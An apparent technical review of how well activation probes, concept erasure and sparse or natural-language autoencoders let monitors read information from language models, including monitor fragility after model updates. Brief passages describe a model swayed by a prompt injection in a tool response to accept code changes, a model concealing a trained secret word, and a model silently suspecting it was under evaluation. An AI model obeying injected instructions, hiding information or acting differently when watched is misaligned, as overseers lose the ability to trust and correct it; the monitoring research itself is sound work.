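The signal was clear in both models at first, but fell below 0.15 around step 16,000 of 143,000. It recovered in the smaller model, but in the larger one it recovered only briefly before it was lost again. Both models kept getting better at predicting text throughout, and the larger one ended up the better predictor despite losing the signal. A falling training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will keep working.

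The cause is unclear. The comparison can't separate the effect of having 24 layers from that of having 16 heads, because no other Pythia size has either. Despite the paper's title, architecture alone doesn't determine the outcome. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but their partial correlations were 0.31 and 0.09. Carmichael attributes the difference to their training.

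The practical benefit of the signal was also small. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and let the probe and the confidence measure each flag 20% of tokens. In GPT-2, 14.9% of all errors were ones that the probe caught and confidence missed. Flagging 20% of tokens at random would catch a fifth of the errors that confidence misses, or 13.0% of all errors, so the probe's advantage over random flagging was 1.9 percentage points.

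On three sets of questions, errors that only the probe caught usually made up 11–13% of the total, but Carmichael did not compute the random baseline for these. The probe barely distinguished fluent falsehoods from true answers.

### Whether a failed probe shows erasure

Carmichael describes the signal in the larger Pythia model as erased. A linear probe alone can't establish that, because it can miss information that a layer stores in full, as in the XOR example.

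He also tried other probes. Linear probes found no strong signal at any layer of the model. A small nonlinear probe raised the result on new text from 0.13 to 0.17, still below the range of the other Pythia models. Since a slightly stronger probe found more, a much stronger one might find more still.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the signal is gone. If the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds for Pythia, the final activation still determines the entire text so far. Someone with unlimited compute could reconstruct the text, run an early copy of the model on it and read the signal from that copy. The information would then be present but extremely hard to use. That may be as bad as erasure for someone who needs a monitor that uses little compute, but a better monitor might still be possible.

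A probe trained on too little data can also miss a readable signal. For the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, Carmichael found almost no signal when he trained the probe on fewer than 450 tokens per activation dimension, but a clear signal with more than 600. The low results were nearly identical each time he retrained the probe, so consistent results don't show that a probe has had enough data. He reports that in the Pythia and Llama models that had weak signals, the signals stayed weak even with ample data.

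A linear probe's failure can prove that information was erased if we know independently that no other probe could do better, as in the Gaussian bottleneck, where the best possible probe is linear. We have no such guarantee for language models, but erasure is more plausible when several kinds of probe fail despite having plenty of data, especially if the same probes succeed on a similar model.

### Reading the original computation

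A monitor can succeed either by detecting a trace of what the model did or by inferring the answer from the conversation. Oldfield and colleagues designed their experiment to test how much the original computation matters.

The researchers' main task used stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model had to answer A for yes or B for no, without writing out any reasoning. The user's message contained a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The researchers ran each story with and without the hint and kept only the cases where the model's answer agreed with the hint. The monitor had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint.

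The monitor was a small set of extra weights added to the model. They switched on only after the conversation ended, when the model was asked whether the hint had changed the answer. This let the monitor use the stored computations from every layer and token instead of one chosen layer. Oldfield and colleagues first checked that such monitors could detect something absent from the text. They added a random vector to the activations, sometimes with its sign reversed, and the monitors learned to report the sign.

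They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of each conversation, which the same model processed afresh:

- **Paraphrased:** another model had rewritten the story in different words.
- **Serialized:** the exact text appeared in a single user message, with tags showing who had written each part.
- **System prompted:** the exact conversation followed a note explaining that it was a replay of an earlier run.

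Every monitor still had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table shows each monitor's *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random case where the hint changed the answer than to a random one where it didn't. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
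| Serialized conversation | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted conversation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gap between the two answers' scores | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original computation gave the best results for all four models, but its advantage over the strongest control was at most 0.014, or about 14 more pairs of cases put in the right order out of every 1,000. For Gemma-4-12B, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

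The method in the last row of the table uses no activations. It measures how strongly the model preferred its answer in the original run, on the assumption that a hint is more likely to have changed the answer if that preference was weak. This measure did nearly as well as the monitors.

The score gap was much less reliable on a second task, in which the model reviewed proposed code changes and a tool's response contained an injected instruction to accept them. For Qwen3-14B, it reached only 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the monitor of the original computation. For Gemma-4-12B, it reached 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the monitor, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

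### Working out the answer from the conversation

A monitor can predict a hint's effect without finding any trace of that effect. Suppose one story makes it obvious that its author was in the wrong, and another is a close call. A hint that the author was wrong probably changed nothing in the first case but may well have decided the second. A monitor that has learned to recognise close calls can therefore predict the hint's effect well from any copy of the conversation, including one the model processed later under a different system prompt.

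In these experiments the model always gave its most likely answer, so the text and the model's weights fully determined what it did. By the data processing inequality, a reader with both and unlimited computation could learn nothing more from the activations. In practice, the activations add usable information because the model has already done some of the work, such as judging how serious the author's behaviour was. A monitor without access to the weights could also learn something new from activations, such as a fact that the model memorised in training and did not mention.

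The small gap between the original and altered conversations does not show that a monitor reading only text would do as well, because the altered versions also passed through the same model, which probably repeated much of the same computation. Oldfield and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, led by Millicent Li and Adam Karvonen, that compared activations with text more directly. In both, methods that read activations had no consistent advantage over methods that read only text.

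Some cases did seem to depend on the original run. In 13–17% of the test examples, the hint changed the answer for one wording of the story but not for the paraphrase, so a general judgement of the story was not enough to predict the outcome. All the monitors did worse on these examples. The monitor of the original computation still had the highest average for every model, often by a wider margin than before. The score gap was much less reliable, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples.

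Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know where the advantage comes from. The advantage also appeared in a test on Qwen3-14B where the monitor read a conversation without a hint and predicted what a hint would have done. The activations could not have contained any trace of a hint's effect, so the monitor must have been reading something about how the model had approached the story itself.

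## Is penalised information gone, or only hidden from one probe?

The signal that Carmichael lost in Pythia faded without anyone trying to remove it. But developers sometimes want a network to discard an attribute, such as a job applicant's gender, so that its decisions can't depend on it. They can penalize the network during training whenever a classifier can read the attribute, or they can edit the activations afterwards. Either method can leave the classifier it targets no better than guessing, but a newly trained or more powerful classifier often still finds the attribute.

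### Training against a classifier

*Adversarial removal* trains three networks together. An encoder turns the input into an activation, a task classifier predicts the wanted label from it, and a second classifier, the *adversary*, predicts the unwanted attribute. The adversary trains to reduce its own loss, while the encoder trains to reduce

(task classifier's loss) − λ × (adversary's loss)

The encoder's objective therefore improves when the adversary does worse. If the adversary ends up doing no better than guessing, the attribute seems to be gone.

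Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the penalised information was gone. They trained encoders to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while hiding the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from wording and location. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and every adversary's final accuracy was within four points of that. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

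| Task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no removal | New classifier, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Depending on the task and attribute, the new classifier kept between 41% and 84% of the original advantage over guessing. Even with only 56% accuracy per tweet, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same author would be right about 89% of the time if the errors were independent.

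One likely reason for the gap is that the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, which it can do by moving the attribute to a direction that the adversary doesn't yet use. A new classifier has an easier task because the encoder no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg also found that tweets whose authors' race remained predictable tended to contain rarer words. They suggest that training had updated the encoder's vectors for these words too few times to remove the signal.

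Stronger adversaries sometimes removed more information about an attribute, but no setting removed it completely. For race and sentiment, using five adversaries together reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but tripling λ raised it to 60.2%. At five times the original λ, the encoder no longer learned to predict sentiment at all.

### Attributes that the task never required

Networks can learn sensitive attributes even when their task doesn't call for them. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained image networks on simple tasks and tried to infer other attributes from the last layer before the output. They also tried removing those attributes, either adversarially or with a variational bottleneck that had an extra penalty on information about them.

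| Task | Inferred attribute | Guessing | No removal | Adversarial removal | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |

The gender classifier could reveal race with 61–62% accuracy even when every face in its training data had the same race. Accuracy was almost the same with mixed training data. Adversarial removal could not have prevented this, because the adversary would have had no examples of other races to learn from.

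Song and Shmatikov also recovered some of the hidden information. They trained a separate network to recognise the attribute, then trained a converter to turn the censored activations into that network's activations. After adversarial removal, this raised accuracy from 12.6% to 19.7% for scenes and from 53.3% to 59.4% for race. By the data processing inequality, the converter could not add information about a new photograph that the censored activation lacked, so the information was still there in a form that the first attack could not fully use.

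The bottleneck did better on scenes, where the converter raised accuracy only from 2.3% to 3.1%. The bottleneck's encoder adds noise, which can erase information, whereas an adversary only discourages readable encodings. But the bottleneck also tended to reduce accuracy on the main task, from 77% to 30% in a network that recognised individual people.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also found that a newly trained logistic regression still recovered considerable information about attributes that adversarial training had targeted. The amount usually fell as the adversarial penalty increased.

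### Removing every linear trace

*Linear concept erasure* edits the activations of a trained network and comes with a mathematical guarantee. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, derives the version that changes the activations least.

Suppose the attribute z is 0 or 1, and let p be the share of examples with z = 1. The covariance between z and any entry xᵢ of the activation is

Cov(xᵢ, z) = p(1 − p) × (mean of xᵢ when z = 1 − mean of xᵢ when z = 0)

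All these covariances are zero exactly when the two groups have the same mean activation. No linear predictor can then beat a constant guess, provided that its loss is *convex*, as squared error and the usual classification loss are. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any linear score, w·x + b.
2. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. This is Jensen's inequality.
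3. Because the score is linear, a group's average score equals the score of its mean activation.
4. Both groups have the same mean activation, so they have the same average score. Giving every example that score does at least as well as the original predictor.

LEACE makes the group means equal by whitening the activations, removing the direction that separates those means, and undoing the whitening. For an attribute with two values, it removes at most one direction. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

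LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. In the two-bit example, where a layer stores a and a XOR b, the mean activation is (½, ½) whether b is 0 or 1. LEACE would therefore change nothing, and a probe that can multiply the two stored values would still recover b perfectly.

Even a linear score with a threshold can fall outside the guarantee, because error rate is not a convex loss. Suppose an activation is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is 1 for 90% of examples and −9 for the rest. Both means are 0, so logistic regression does no better than it would by ignoring the activation, but flagging every activation above ½ catches 90% of the second group with no false alarms. A monitor that uses a threshold could therefore work on activations that pass a linear erasure test.

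Belrose and colleagues conjecture that any practical edit that hides an attribute from every nonlinear probe will also damage other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. An activation could even contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### What remains after linear erasure

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the erased information nonlinear probes can still recover. They applied LEACE to four vision models' activations on celebrity photographs, using 85 pairings of a task with an attribute to hide. On the examples used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538–0.554 across the four models, because the guarantee holds only approximately for new data. Nonlinear probes averaged 0.863–0.903.

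The researchers also tried to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube while preserving the signs of a collapsed lung. This is difficult because doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A score of 1 for every collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would therefore average 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. Making these averages equal requires lowering the scores of images with tubes by 0.77 relative to the rest. Among images that all show a collapsed lung, a low score would then indicate a tube.

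He and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are associated. If an edit hides the attribute from linear probes across all examples but preserves any linear signal for the task, some linear signal for the attribute must remain among examples with the same task label.

After LEACE, a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. Applying the constraint within each diagnosis instead brought the probe's AUROC back up to 0.865, with the attacker's at 0.767. An audit that withheld the diagnosis from the attacker would have missed the remaining leak. The attacker's AUROC was then 0.804, which looks safe because the diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUROC of 0.886.

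### Tests for erasure

The most direct test is to freeze the network and train new probes of increasing capacity from scratch. If larger probes do better on new examples, the smaller ones were missing information that the layer holds. When a method relies on noise, the test should also give the probe repeated readings of the same activation. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to hide sensitive attributes, reports tests against attacker networks with 3 and 10 hidden layers and against attacks that averaged 5 or 50 noisy copies of the same activation. Averaging made the attribute easier to recover, because the mean of 50 copies has about a seventh of the noise of one copy.

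Testing several layers can show where the information becomes unreadable, but a later layer may make it readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore edited every layer of a language model in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed. When they removed linear information about parts of speech from LLaMA 7B this way, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. The model evidently depends on this information or on something closely tied to it.

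The layer where a property is easiest to read is not necessarily the layer where it matters most. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers.

An untrained copy of the network provides a baseline. Hermann and Lampinen's probes read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet, so reading colour from a trained one would not show that the network had learned about colour in training. If a probe does worse on the trained network than on the untrained one, training has made the attribute harder to read.

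A powerful probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks* test for this by giving each word a random label that stays the same in training and testing. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also gets 90% on the random labels, it may have learned mostly to recognise individual words and look up their labels. Shuffling the labels of individual examples instead shows how high a score can get by chance. For the chest X-rays, He and colleagues used shuffled labels to set a margin and counted a leak only if the AUROC was clearly above 0.578.

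Reconstruction can reveal attributes that nobody thought to label. If a method such as SipIt recovers the exact prompt, the activations it used must contain everything that the prompt reveals about its author. A poor reconstruction is much weaker evidence that information is gone, because the decoder may be weak or may lose a faint detail that a dedicated probe could find.

Failure on all of these tests shows only that the probes tried could not extract the attribute from the layers tested with the available data. Proving that the attribute is gone requires an upper limit on what any probe could recover. One way is to show that inputs with different attributes produce identical activations, as when ReLU sets them all to zero. Another is to add a known amount of noise. For example, if a noisy layer carries at most 2 bits about its input, no probe can reliably identify which of 365 equally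 common scenes was the input, because that takes 8.5 bits. Without noise or rounding, different inputs seldom produce exactly the same activation, so an adversarial penalty usually hides an attribute without erasing it.

### Monitors after a model update

A monitor can also lose a signal by accident when developers update the model it reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes at six layers, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

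Some updates quantized the model. Others fine-tuned it with *LoRA*, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The added weights can stay separate or be merged into the original ones. *QLoRA* does the same on a quantized model. Duan classed a drop in AUROC as large if it was at least 0.05, and as a failure if AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Comparisons | Large drop | Failure |
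|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate weights | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These monitors still worked after quantization, even though Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that it can remove many rare facts from a model's answers. The two results are compatible because the monitors detect properties of the prompt, which the model can compute from the text it is given, while a rare fact has to come from the weights. The tests also differed, since Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations to 4 bits, while most of Duan's quantized models had only their weights rounded to 4 bits.

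The monitor for personal information was the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons. The refusal monitor was the most stable, with large drops in 8%. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations that the personal information monitor read. But other fine-tuning targeted refusals and barely affected the refusal monitor, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break its monitor.

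In most cases, the signal had moved and not disappeared. In 42 comparisons, Duan trained a new linear probe on the updated model, and it typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair needs no labels:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new models.
2. Fit a map that converts the new activations into the old ones.
3. Apply the map to each new activation before giving it to the original probe.

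Duan tried this on 216 comparisons. In 105, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it regained half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the average results were close to full recovery. For personal information, AUROC returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

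Duan could also partly predict which monitors would degrade, using only the type of update and measurements of the original model and probe. When the predictor's training data excluded an entire family of updates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. The evidence comes from only two fairly small models, but it suggests that developers should retest their monitors after any fine-tuning.

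### Different scores from the same model

Activations can change slightly even when the weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The number of requests a system processes together, called the *batch size*, can change this order.

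In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested probes on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam text messages. Only 0.076% of their classifications at the last token of the prompt changed between settings.

Verdicts changed more often when the probes read text that the model was generating, with 2.8% differing by the twentieth generated token. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses, and therefore the text that follows. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size led the two runs to generate different tokens in 25% of cases by that point. Where the tokens had differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they had matched. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered no verdicts.

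Most of these changes didn't show up in average accuracy. At the twentieth token, it moved by only 0.31 points, because about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Monitors for rare misuse might be affected more, since they use strict thresholds on harder examples.

Running Gemma-3-4B in float16 did erase information. Float16 can't store numbers above 65,504, and some of the model's activations exceeded that. Every entry at the three deepest layers Khatri recorded became "not a number", whatever the prompt, so no probe could have recovered anything from them.

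## What do sparse autoencoders and text descriptions of activations leave out?

A probe finds only properties that someone has named and labelled in advance. To look for others, researchers translate activations into a form that people can inspect, either a short list of active entries from a learned dictionary or a description in words. Both translations are bottlenecks, so by the data processing inequality, a monitor that reads only the translation can't recover information the translation dropped, even if the model kept it.

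### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, a, of which only a few are nonzero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the encoder and decoder as

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is ReLU or a similar function. Each entry of a is a *latent*, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

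‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(a)

where S(a) is the sum of the latents' sizes or the number of nonzero latents. A *TopK* autoencoder needs no such penalty, because it keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, latents of 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.2 become 3, 1, 0 and 0.

A sparse autoencoder's code can lose information even when each latent matches one feature, as researchers hope it will. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with three features stored in a plane, 120° apart, whose strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the activation (0.17, 0.30). A simple autoencoder that has learned exactly the right directions computes 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and ReLU changes the last value to zero. Any activation whose second number is 0.30 and whose first is between −0.17 and 0.17 gets this same code. The code therefore loses the first number, which a linear probe could still read from the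 activation. The paper proves that the problem disappears when features are so rare that two almost never appear together.

### Three meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers use the term *dark matter* for what a sparse autoencoder leaves out, but Shi and colleagues point out that the term covers three different quantities. The second and third rows of the table come from *transcoders*, related tools that imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activation.

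| Quantity | Model | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations that the reconstruction misses | Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 35% |
| Influence on the output that passes through the error, not the latents | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts for which the researchers got no satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 75% |

These figures can't be converted into one another, because a part of the activation with little variance can have a large effect. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers replaced a component holding only 6–7% of the variance of one concept's vector with the corresponding component from another concept. The second concept then appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped everything else instead.

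Unexplained variance falls slowly as the dictionary grows. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained fraction as 0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317), where M is the number of latents in the dictionary. By this formula, 16,384 latents leave 31% of the variance unexplained, and about a million leave 22%. The formula never falls below 18.6% for a dictionary of any size, but that floor is an extrapolation.

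Engels and colleagues also tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts an autoencoder's error. If the autoencoder has no latent for some feature, its error contains that feature's direction multiplied by the feature's strength, and a linear function can predict this part. On open autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, linear regression explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, averaged over its coordinates, and 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared size. In wider autoencoders, the predictable part of the error was smaller, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same.

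*Shrinkage* can also make an autoencoder's error predictable, so predictable error doesn't prove that features are missing. A penalty on the latents' sizes makes reconstructions too small, as soft thresholding does. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measures this with a factor γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the error. An autoencoder that always returned 0.8x would have γ = 0.8 and an error of 0.2x. That error would be perfectly predictable, and a monitor could remove it by dividing the reconstructions by 0.8.

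However, autoencoders seem to miss some features. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. They argue that general-purpose dictionaries use up their latents on common patterns. When they trained autoencoders only on medical questions, the reconstructions explained 15–20% more variance than those of general dictionaries, and less of the remaining error was linear.

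High explained variance can also hide a large reconstruction error. In many language models, a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Most of what a monitor is meant to detect is probably in this remaining variance. Training without the dominant direction and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside it by about a third in this model, but by less than 5% in the others tested.

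### Latents that do not match features

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct an activation accurately even when its latents don't mean what they appear to mean. One cause is *absorption*, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose an activation contains "animal" and "dog" in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and "dog" never appears without "animal". Using a separate latent for each feature incurs a sparsity penalty of 2 whenever "dog" appears. A single dog latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. The "animal" latent then doesn't activate for dogs, so a monitor that relies on it would miss them.

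In Gemma-2-2B, Shi and colleagues describe a latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate latent carried the first-letter information for that word. Removing that second latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The average rate of this pattern, called absorption, reached about 35% in some dictionaries and rose with their width and sparsity. These measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. Absorption doesn't erase the general feature from the code, so a monitor that reads all the latents may still find it.

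A sparse autoencoder that allows too few active latents merges features that tend to occur together. Suppose feature A accompanies feature B 80% of the time, both have strength 1, and the autoencoder can activate only one latent. On inputs containing B, a latent that adds B alone leaves an average squared error of 0.8. A latent that adds B plus 0.8 of A leaves only 0.16, so training favours the mixture.

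Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a sparse autoencoder can learn mixtures of features when too few latents are allowed to be active. Their data had 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder that used 11 latents on average learned every feature correctly. One limited to 5 learned mixtures, which gave a lower error (2.73) than the correct dictionary did under the same limit (4.88). Its latents also picked up negative amounts of features that rarely occurred with the ones they mainly represented. Raising the limit to 11 later in training did not fully repair the damage. Allowing too many active latents also produced mixtures, but left many latents correct.

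In this test, the dictionary's directions overlapped least when the number of active latents was right, so researchers can use the overlap to choose that number when they don't know the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active latents.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without finding the features that produced them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated activations of 64 numbers from 256 known features and trained 200 autoencoders on them, with a penalty on the latents' sizes. The squared error was at most about a thousandth of the activations' average squared length. Yet no autoencoder recovered all 256 features, and only 0.4% of features had a closely matching direction of their own. The share of latents active at once was 10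 to 28 times the true share of features present. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and none of another 3,300 runs with a more common training method recovered all the features.

These codes had lost almost nothing, since they rebuilt the activations so well. A classifier that used all the latents might therefore work, even though a person interpreting one latent at a time would be misled. Plascencia tested only the basic design, so the result may not apply to others. Shi and colleagues review another synthetic test, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features and a different design recovered 0.03%.

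Latents can also change from one training run to the next. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 expected in a random 50. The dominant direction caused this, because an autoencoder can rebuild it from many different combinations of latents. In the affected models, removing that direction before training raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

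### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Latents can help a monitor only by making information in the activation easier to use, for instance when there are few labelled examples.

A chess-playing model allows a clear comparison because the properties of each board position are known. According to Shi and colleagues, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1 at identifying these properties with single latents, and 0.85 at rebuilding the board from selected latents. Linear probes on the original activations scored 0.98 on both. The model therefore represented the board in an easily readable form, and the autoencoders lost some of that information or spread it over several latents.

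The survey reports a 2025 study of language models in which Kantamneni and colleagues tested four conditions where a sparse code might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, logistic regression on raw activations beat probes on autoencoder latents in all four. The latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Wu and colleagues also found that autoencoders were not competitive with probes and other simple methods for detecting concepts.

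Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly defend sparse autoencoders. In Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders gave the best probing results when the number of active latents was near the number their method recommends, so earlier tests may have used poorly tuned autoencoders. But good results for latents also need to be compared with a baseline. When researchers froze the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder, single latents still scored 0.69 at detecting named concepts, compared with 0.72 after full training.

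A probe on raw activations is usually the better choice for detecting a known type of misuse when labelled examples are available. Autoencoders are more useful for discovery, since they need no labels and may reveal a property nobody thought to test for.

### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

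1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a token's initial vector and writes a description.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and predicts the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate predictions, while the reconstructor learns to predict better from them.

Both copies first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation, since otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. The finished systems explain 60–80% of the variance, so 20–40% is lost in the translation into words. The researchers also rescale every activation to length 1, so its original length is lost too.

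These descriptions can reveal information that the model's output omits. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model suspected it was being evaluated when it had not said so. They did this more often on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

The descriptions also contain false details. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The reward does not require a description to be true, so a wrong name could persist if it helps the reconstructor approximate the activation.

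More training does not reduce the rate of verifiably false claims in text descriptions of activations, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that with more training, the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also add more unsupported details.

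The Flow-NLA paper traces part of the problem to having the reconstructor predict a single activation. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average squared error, so both descriptions get the same reward even if one is more accurate. Flow-NLA instead predicts the distribution of activations that fit a description. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

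Claims about the input are easier to check than claims about the model's computation. If a description of a model's activations on a baking recipe mentions dogs, it clearly doesn't match the text, but the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* cautions that this mismatch doesn't prove the description wrong about what the model was computing.

### Why a description omits something

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the model's direct answers.

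They give three reasons why a description might still omit something:

- **The activation may not contain it.** Descriptions soon stopped getting better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither further training nor access to more layers helped.
- **Training may not reward it.** Descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction improved. Details that help little with reconstruction may have given way to details that help more.
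- **The verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet.** Descriptions kept getting better for most of training at revealing a secret word that a model had been trained to conceal.

The choice of activations also affects what is left out. The standard version reads only layer 24, but some secret words were easier to recover from earlier layers. Averaging activations over several tokens makes it possible to cover long transcripts with less compute, but it can hide a brief signal. The secret word became harder to recover as the averaging window grew, because it appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply. Signs that the model represented information as invented became easier to detect as the window grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage.

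Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by using another model to reward true statements and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### Readers that answer questions or list instructions

*Predictive concept decoders* combine the two approaches. They pass an activation through a small set of active concepts, and a language model then uses those concepts to predict the original model's behaviour. A person can inspect the concepts behind each answer, but the answer can't use any information from the activation that the concepts leave out.

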